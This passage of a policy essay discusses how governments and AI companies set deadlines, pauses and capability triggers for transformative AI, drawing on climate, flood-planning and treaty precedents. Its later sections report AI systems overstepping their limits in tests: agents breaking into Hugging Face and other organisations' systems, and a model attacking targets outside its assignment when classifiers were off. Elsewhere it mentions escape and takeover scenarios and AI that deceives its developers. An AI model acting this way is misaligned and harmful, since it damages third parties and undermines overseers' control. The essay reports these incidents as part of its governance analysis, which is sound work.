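In Mosca's terms, X is above zero for such an agreement. Suppose it must be in place two years before AI could take over the world (X) and takes eight years to negotiate (Y), about as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. X + Y is then ten years. Counting from the end of 2026, Ord's median of 2038 leaves two years to spare. If AI could take over as soon as it matched top experts, Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would make the agreement six years late. Encryption planners face a similar gap for long-lived secrets, but they can still protect new messages,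 whereas a partial power-sharing agreement may protect nobody.

For a benefits agency, X is roughly zero, because workers who lose their jobs in 2035 aren't harmed by the lack of a payment system in 2027. The urgency of the encryption case therefore doesn't apply to the agency, and officials have to justify its deadline by its own lead time and the harm late payments would cause.

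## Deadlines and delays chosen for their effects

The arrival date that planners estimate and count back from depends partly on what people do, including what they do after hearing a forecast. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Forecasts that AGI will come soon attract money and talented researchers, which may speed its arrival, but they also persuade governments that regulation is urgent, which may delay it. Forecasts of a distant arrival can reduce investment or make officials complacent.

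Moore's law began as a forecast and became a plan. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. By the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association was using the trend as the baseline for its roadmaps, so companies, investors and governments could plan research around the same dates. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind their competitors if they progressed more slowly than the trend.

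A date can coordinate people in this way if they control the outcome and each of them gains by keeping up with the others. Chipmakers met both conditions. Governments control their own laws and agencies, but a state that restricts its AI companies on schedule may lose out if other states don't.

Early forecasts can also work against the aims of the people who publish them. Millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, read the *AI 2027* scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A warning that reaches regulators also reaches investors, whose money may speed up AI development and leave governments less time to respond. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the benefit of warning regulators.

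If a forecast leads governments to delay AI, it will look wrong afterwards. Suppose forecasters expect superintelligence in 2030, governments respond, and it arrives in 2040. The forecasters may have been right about what would have happened without the delay, but nobody can check. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give the arrival date under different policies. These would also be more useful to officials, who need to know how much a decision would change the date.

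### What a delay buys

If institutions need eight years to prepare and AI will arrive in five, a three-year delay closes the gap. A three-year pause might not produce one, because some progress continues during a pause. Companies that stop their largest training runs can still improve their algorithms and buy chips. If a share f of normal progress continues during a pause of P years, the arrival date moves back by

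P × (1 − f)

A pause in which half of normal progress continued would have to last six years to gain three.

Better algorithms alone can cancel much of the delay that a pause creates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. It cites an estimate that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given ability by three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run could match today's largest permitted run in just over four years, because the two thresholds differ by a factor of 100 and 3^4.2 is about 100. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well, although they consider such restrictions a bad idea in most fields.

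The gain also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A delay also takes time to arrange. States have to negotiate it, locate the chips and send inspectors before anyone builds the AI they want to delay. If that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, it would come too late for a government with five years left. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later, which would at least let some of the work begin before states agree on the rest.

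### Where the lengths come from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) names Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) clarifies that the signatories didn't ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products.

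The letter called for labs and independent experts to spend those six months developing and adopting shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. But it didn't estimate how long this would take. The UK took 19 months to go from announcing its AI taskforce to publishing a joint pre-release test, so six months was probably too short for the protocols, though it may have seemed a length companies could accept.

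The leading labs did not pause for the six months the letter requested. When that period ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Publicity from the letter may have contributed to these, but ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and was already worrying politicians.

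*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the nonprofit ControlAI, proposes a 20-year delay. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes the plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish beyond it. During the delay, states would create international institutions that can withstand their rivalries, and scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and design AI that is safe from the start. These tasks explain why the delay should be long, but the plan's summary gives no duration for either. Many guesses would add up to 20 years, such as eight for a treaty and twelve for a new science, but nobody can know in advance how long a new science will take to discover.

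In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers, and nobody can calculate that risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering.

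Metzinger's argument supports a ban until scientists understand consciousness much better, which might take ten years or a hundred. It gives no reason to choose 2050 specifically. Metzinger seems to accept this and treat the year as a revisable default, since he would let research end the ban sooner or extend it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) claims that his argument rests on a category error, which would undermine the case for a ban of any length.

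If Metzinger is right about the danger, when the ban starts matters more than when it ends. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) cites a survey in which 67 specialists gave a median 20% chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2030. A ban agreed in 2035 could come too late to prevent this, even if it ran until 2050.

The most detailed recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the US and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They use the decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. These tasks are specific, but the length of the delay isn't based on how long they would take. A team that found alignment harder than expected would need more time.

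The delay also applies only to superintelligence. In the same scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and economic growth is still "roughly doubling every year". A benefits agency that treated 2040 as its deadline would be unprepared for most of a decade.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in September 2026 and spoke of "an extra year or two". He meant time gained over the current pace, and the phrase gives neither an arrival date nor the time that any preparation needs. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, the US and China could gain about that much time without enforcing a pause elsewhere. A year or two could be well worth having, even if it is too short for most treaties. It would be long enough for the fastest of the American workplace standards, but not for the average one.

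### Delays that end on a condition

Other proposals have no end date. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible criteria, including a years-long record of solving problems in the alignment field, an established consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

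The length of these bans does depend on the work, because they last until it is done. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want states to prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly, because early AGI might not be good enough to solve the problem and people might not be able to trust its answers.

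It is much harder to tell when such a ban should end, because scientists could argue for years about whether they have a consensus, whereas anyone can check whether six months have passed. A ban with an end date lapses unless states renew it, while a conditional ban continues unless they agree to lift it. Someone who mainly fears extinction will therefore prefer the conditional ban. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, and doubts that politicians ever give up a power, will want an end date.

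Past pauses have ended both quickly and very slowly. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to defer certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until people understood the hazards better. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. The profession was small enough to write the rules itself, and little money was at stake yet.

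The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the mid-1980s and to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force because lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. An AI ban depends much more on enforcement, because a single country that built superintelligence would defeat its purpose, while a whaling ban is still useful after one country leaves.

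### An agreement by the end of 2026

Some campaigners press governments to hurry rather than developers to wait. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, asks for an agreement to be operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, which left governments 15 months.

The organisers explain the date by saying that waiting longer could leave less technical and political room to intervene, while cross-border harm becomes much more likely. They also cite a forecast in which experts' median date for AI that could copy itself and spread across the internet was 2027. These are good reasons to act soon, but they don't show that states can negotiate and enforce a treaty in 15 months. A median of 2027 also leaves a substantial chance that such AI arrives before the deadline.

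The organisers' suggested next steps are much less ambitious than the call. By the end of 2026, states could initiate a UN resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could issue a statement launching talks on a treaty. The call therefore asks for a finished agreement by the time the organisers' own plan would only begin negotiations. This ambiguity doesn't stop the call from working as a slogan, but a foreign ministry needs to know which goal is meant before it can decide how many lawyers to assign.

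The campaign has made some progress. In its first six months, it held six workshops in five countries and drew diplomats from more than twenty. Participants at every workshop named the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The number of prominent supporters rose from over 200 to over 300.

Agreement on areas of risk is still far from a treaty. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the campaign, explains that a red line has to be precise enough to test. A ban on AI copying itself without permission comes fairly close, but a ban on AI seeking power is much less precise, because it is unclear whether it would cover a persuasive answer or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task. Developers would then have to show that their systems will stay within the limits, and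 for many current language models, the article concludes that "probably they cannot". States would therefore be agreeing to rules that many products already on sale might not meet.

The full agreement was almost certainly out of reach by December 2026. States had just extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028, and António Guterres had called for a global framework on AI risks, which suggests that none was about to appear. A ministerial statement that opened negotiations could still meet the weaker version of the deadline.

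Fifteen months can be enough time to negotiate a treaty. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Like the red-lines organisers, Axworthy chose the date for its effect. The deadline probably helped, because it kept the talks out of a UN forum where any state could block them.

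However, campaigners had been working on the mine ban since 1992, and everyone knew what a landmine was. The organisers of the red-lines call rightly cite the mine treaty as proof that smaller powers can make binding law without the largest ones, and it protected many people even though the US, Russia and China did not join. But an AI treaty without the US and China would leave out most of the companies it needs to restrain.

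### Twelve years to save the climate

Once the public adopts a deadline for action, people can start to treat it as the date of the disaster, as some did with climate change. In October 2018 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reported on how to limit global warming to 1.5°C. In the modelled paths that did so with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe, and some politicians and protesters then talked as if the catastrophe were due in 2030.

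The IPCC had described a milestone on a path to a chosen goal. It hadn't predicted a disaster for 2030 or said that action would be useless afterwards. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide does some harm, so missing the milestone makes things worse, but cutting emissions afterwards still helps.

Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues criticized the new slogan in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They argued that a fixed deadline has little basis in the science and could justify drastic emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They also worried about what people would think once the date passed and the world had not ended. They believed the IPCC had a responsibility to challenge the deadline in public.

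Gernot Wagner and Constantine Samaras took a milder position in the New York Times that September. They agreed that there was no cliff in 2030, but they defended the date as a fair description of how soon governments had to act, because cuts on that scale have to start long before they show up in the totals. Both positions can be true, and the disagreement is largely about whether the public will understand the date as a guide to how soon governments must act or as a prediction of a cliff.

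An earlier climate deadline has passed. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, and five colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. They warned that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable. Their milestones for 2020 included raising electric cars' share of new car sales to at least 15%.

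Emissions fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic, but by 2022 they were above their pre-pandemic level. Electric cars made up about 4% of sales in 2020 and passed the target of 15% in 2023, three years late. Campaigners and governments kept working toward new dates, 2030 and 2050. Because the pandemic overshadowed everything else in 2020, we can't tell from this episode how much trust is lost when a deadline is missed. But the targets were still useful after their date, because people could see how far behind they were and in which industries.

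An AI deadline might not allow such a late recovery. If an agreement on sharing power is worthless once one state has superintelligence, then achieving 15% of it three years late would be useless. AI may have a real cutoff after which preparation is too late, but nobody knows when it is, and picking a year for a campaign doesn't help to identify it.

### Do deadlines make people faster?

The psychologist Dan Ariely and the marketing researcher Klaus Wertenbroch tested deadlines by paying people to find errors in three texts over three weeks, with a deduction for each day they were late. Participants who had to hand in one text a week found more errors, and were late less often, than those who could hand in everything at the end. Those who chose their own deadlines came in between.

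Later experiments have been less encouraging. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that the deadlines didn't make them more likely to finish their tasks. Stephen Knowles and colleagues asked people to fill in a survey that would earn money for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline at all. People with no deadline were the most likely to respond, and people with a month were the least likely. The researchers suspect that people given a month felt free to put it off.

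These were small tasks for individuals, so they are weak evidence about treaties. But "society has ten years to prepare" could plausibly have the same effect as the month-long deadline, since every official who hears it can leave the work to a successor. The positive result also came from frequent deadlines with a penalty. The red-lines campaign has intermediate steps, such as the AI summit in India in February 2026 and the UN meeting in Geneva in July, but governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

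### When the date passes quietly

Missing a target mainly embarrasses the people who were supposed to meet it. If there is no red-lines agreement in January 2027, the campaign can blame governments. When a prediction fails, however, the people who gave the warning are embarrassed. Toby Ord warns that if 2027 passes without incident, people who have talked as if transformative AI would arrive by then will lose credibility they may badly need later.

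Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of how serious this could be. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from US tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern US, the false-alarm rate in people's home counties didn't predict whether they took protective action, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

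The surveys rely on what people say they do, and the death figures could reflect other differences between places. The evidence is therefore mixed even for tornadoes, where people get repeated warnings and soon learn whether each one was right. A warning about AI in 2027 would be closer to a single alarm, and if it proved false, opponents of regulation would keep reminding people of it.

Good planning makes the problem worse, because a government that prepares for the 10th percentile of a forecast should expect that date to pass without transformative AI nine times out of ten. If it then sets a second date and later a third, each with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before the new date, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three will pass without it. Anyone who took the dates as predictions will then think the government has been wrong three times.

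Warnings seem to work better when they include the odds. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants use overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Reducing false alarms made little difference to how well they decided, but adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow it. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2028, someone who was told "a 10% chance by 2027" has less reason to feel deceived than someone who was told "2027".

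### A date as a commitment

A date can be justified as a commitment even if it isn't a good prediction. The people who accept it need to think that the work is worth finishing soon and that they can finish it by then, and sharing a date has to help them act together. These conditions can hold even if AI doesn't arrive the following year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the US and China because an intelligence explosion is credible, a reason that doesn't require him to think it is likely or know when it would happen.

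But people can commit only themselves to a deadline. When the White House sets a date for replacing encryption, it can give its agencies orders and a budget. The organisers of the red-lines call set a date for governments that had never accepted it, so the date is a demand until they do. Such demands can be reasonable, and the one for a mine ban succeeded, but officials shouldn't plan as though they will be met.

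The people who choose a date should then say openly that they chose it, and why they didn't choose a year earlier or later. "We want this by 2030 because we think agencies can manage it" is a good reason. The AI Futures Project does something like this when it calls its 2040 plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". If the real reason for a six-month pause is that companies would refuse a longer one, its supporters should admit that the work may take longer than six months.

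Anyone who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive should give the date they believe, even if an earlier one might make governments act. Other people use the same forecasts to make different decisions. A researcher who hears that AI will arrive in two years may abandon a valuable five-year project, and an investor may put more money into the race to build it. Once officials suspect that forecasters adjust their dates to influence policy, they will start to discount honest forecasts as well.

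People who set a deadline should say beforehand what they will do if it is missed. The organisers of the red-lines call will probably be in this position in January 2027. They could report which of their proposed steps governments took, and then choose a new date. This time they should make clear whether the date is for opening negotiations or for finishing them, because the two can be years apart.

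## Acting on observed signs instead of dates

Governments can agree now on what they will do when a trigger occurs, without setting a date. A trigger is an observable event chosen in advance as the signal to act or to review a plan. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 can accept the same trigger as someone who expects it in 2060, because the second person thinks the agreement will require little more than regular testing for decades.

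Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach for AI companies in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if they aren't ready. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting this advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights. Until a developer can ensure both, it shouldn't deploy or even store such a model.

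Nobody can directly test whether a model can help novices build biological weapons, because that would mean letting novices build them. Testers can instead give people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or simply ask the model biology questions. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from having this capability, while one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposes acting once the tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. He accepts that testers will probably never rule a capability out completely, since better prompting or new tools might reveal it later.

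In a December follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) noted that AI companies and governments had both taken a significant interest. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

### Adaptive pathways

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a more general version from water management, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for planning when nobody can agree on the probabilities. For each measure, planners estimate the conditions under which it will stop being good enough. They then map which measures could replace it at that point, and which early choices would rule out later ones. Finally, they decide what to monitor so they know when to switch.

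Suppose a dike is high enough until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and its replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea is rising 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 7.5 centimetres during construction, so work must start when the rise reaches 42.5 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work must start at 35 centimetres. The planners need to know how fast the sea is rising, but not the year in which the dike will fail.

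London's flood plan, *Thames Estuary 2100*, works roughly this way, with provisional dates. Officials expect London to need a new or improved barrier by about 2070 and plan to choose one by about 2040. They monitor sea level and other indicators and move the dates when the measurements change. In 2023 they brought forward the raising of some upriver defences from 2065 to 2050.

Planners preparing for AI have less reliable signs to act on than planners preparing for sea-level rise. Tests of AI change often and scores sometimes jump, whereas tide gauges measure the same quantity every year and the sea rises gradually.

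### How early a sign must appear

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The sign has to appear at least one lead time before the harm, and earlier still if people need time to confirm it:

time from sign to harm ≥ time to confirm the sign + lead time

A trigger still depends on a forecast, but of the time between two events instead of the date when a capability will arrive. This interval is usually shorter than the time until the capability arrives, and people can often measure it for earlier capabilities. Two officials could disagree by 30 years about when AI will be able to shut down a power grid and still agree that criminals will get AI that can do this about six months after the leading company does.

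If the interval is too short, planners can choose an earlier sign, though this will cause more false alarms. They can also shorten the response by doing part of the work beforehand, or try to delay the harm.

### Adaptation buffers

For AI misuse, the important interval is the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that governments should use this time to strengthen society's defences. She opposes trying to contain dangerous AI indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

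Comparing closed models with open-weight models suggests how long the buffer is. People can use closed models only through the developer, while anyone can run open-weight models without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

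The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. In a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

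The institute also describes a second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, as four to seven months behind. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new, so its lag there was presumably longer than seven months. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

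Other measurements give longer gaps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be partly because people who run private tests sometimes get open models from outside providers, whose versions can be worse than the originals.

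The table shows the latest a response can start, relative to when the capability first appears at the frontier, and still be ready before the capability is widely available.

| Lead time | 4-month buffer | 7-month buffer | 10-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months after | 6 months after | 9 months after |
| 6 months | 2 months before | 1 month after | 4 months after |
| 1 year | 8 months before | 5 months before | 2 months before |
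| 3 years | 32 months before | 29 months before | 26 months before |

Even with the longest of these buffers, a response that takes a year has to start before the frontier capability appears. Most laws and workplace standards take even longer.

Planners would therefore need an earlier sign, and choosing one requires them to forecast how fast AI will improve. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability appears when the best models reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's software tasks, and the buffer is four months. A one-year response has to start eight months before the ability appears. At that point the models' horizon would be about two and a half hours if it doubles every 89 days, but about seven hours if it doubles every 207 days. If planners set the trigger at seven hours and progress was fast, they would finish more than four months late. If they set it at two and a half hours and progress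 was slow, they would start ten months earlier than necessary. These errors are much smaller than the decades that separate forecasts of transformative AI, but finishing four months late could still mean that attackers have the ability before hospitals have their defences.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that companies delay the wide release of new capabilities and that researchers get better at forecasting them so that preparation can start before anyone demonstrates them. In 2025 she thought it was already time to prepare for AI that could help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so.

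Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions on AI companies can gain a few months at most, and that anything longer would require licences for models and limits on open ones. They would rather pay for better defences at schools, hospitals and power grids. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, which have been free for years and which defenders now use routinely. They concede that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites, and that the US government is bad at the slow, cooperative work their plan needs. The government's weakness here is a good reason to begin now, because it can't do that work in a four-month buffer.

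The buffer does not protect against a frontier model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the harm came before any release and there was no time to adapt. Toner says she is much less confident that adapting over time would work against AI that escapes human control.

### Signs in the labour market

Sarma and colleagues would time security measures by AI's capabilities and labour policy by its economic effects. They point out that security agencies therefore need access to models before release. Labour ministries can use official statistics on job losses, wages and productivity. Support for research should continue at a steady pace regardless of forecasts, because research programmes and training take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them is expensive.

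Acting on observed harm has worked for gradual problems. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, then fell despite growing traffic, thanks to seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But waiting for harm also meant that people died on the roads for decades before these measures brought the number of deaths down.

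Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, benefits that workers can take from job to job, and funding for higher unemployment insurance all require years of legislative and administrative work. The legislature should therefore pass the law years before the trigger is met, so that the labour ministry can then start payments quickly.

The US already uses a trigger like this to extend unemployment benefits. Under a programme that Congress created in 1970, states pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Payments can begin within weeks because Congress has already approved them. But the comparison with earlier years ends the payments if unemployment stays high without rising further. This happened so widely after the 2008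 recession that Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. If AI put people out of work permanently, a rule like this would end their extra payments before they found jobs. Sarma and colleagues warn that displacement could also be too sudden for retraining to help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework has thresholds called High and Critical. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the 2024 version allowed the company to continue developing a model only if safeguards kept its risk at High or below, and to deploy it only at Medium or below. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. A defender who began a one-year project at the High rating would still have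 had about five months of work left by then.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a company should under Karnofsky's scheme.

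OpenAI began a limited rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the August announcement. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The company could probably move this quickly because it already had most of the tools, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The release's safety depends heavily on these classifiers. According to The Next Web, when the AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs.

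Almost no public body could have done much in those 27 days. A hospital that wants to protect itself has longer, because most attackers will have to wait until they can get the same ability without OpenAI's safeguards. If open models stay four to seven months behind, that will happen between January and April 2027. It may take longer. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models.

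Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one of the two models that made those jumps in April. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations that maintain or defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

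Anthropic announced no date for a general release of Mythos Preview, but the defenders' head start also depended on other developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model in the institute's April finding, to customers that same month, with safeguards. By 9 June Anthropic had published a safety report on two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The selected defenders therefore probably had nearly exclusive access for a few weeks, and an advantage over attackers without such models for some months.

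Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its own commitment. The policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2024, Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments could include a similar exception for cases where a less careful developer was close to building more capable models, though he hoped such cases weren't imminent. In 2026 several companies were close enough to overtake one another within months, so a pledge with this exception would rarely have required a pause.

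Despite the change, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had stopped some riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But a government that relies on a company's trigger needs to know that the company will keep its promise even when doing so is expensive. Karnofsky himself wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would have to replace those commitments.

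### When the sign appears and nobody acts

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tying automatic responses to observed signs. AI has passed professional examinations, mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and reached consumers quickly, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. The researchers explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

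*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and argues from the same history that companies should pause now. It imagines the triggers for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their goals, and argues that AI has met or nearly met all of them. But nobody promised to pause at those triggers, and it is easy to choose thresholds once we know which ones AI has crossed. Some of the inaction may also have been right. AI passed law exams without replacing lawyers, so passing them would have been a poor trigger for emergency government measures.

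Sarma and colleagues still want triggers, but mainly for reviewing plans. They suggest that officials reconsider any plan that assumes a long wait once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. A review is easier to promise than a ban because it commits officials only to looking at the evidence, but that also means it can end without action.

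Fixed review dates make it harder to ignore a sign, because officials have to meet whether or not anyone agrees that it has appeared. Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months, together with predefined triggers that automatically tighten access to AI or suspend its use. Nobody has tested this combination, but the measured buffers suggest that six months is too long. With a four-month buffer, a capability that appeared at the frontier just after one review would be widely available before the next review. Quarterly reviews would leave officials at least a month, which is enough time to activate an existing plan, such as an emergency payment scheme or a prepared order to patch government computers, but not to design a new one.

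Someone also has to measure the sign, and AI companies have reasons not to share what they know. A company that reports how much of its research is done by AI may help its competitors and attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues think companies may need to agree on common measures, perhaps with government help. They also want outside organisations to test models continuously. METR's review of Anthropic was a step toward this, despite the redactions.

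The wording of a trigger matters as much as the access needed to check it. Anthropic was well past the 50% trigger for automated research by May 2026 if the measure is AI's share of its approved code, but still at 26% in August if the measure is the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Officials who adopted this trigger without choosing a measure would have to decide afterward whether it had already been met.
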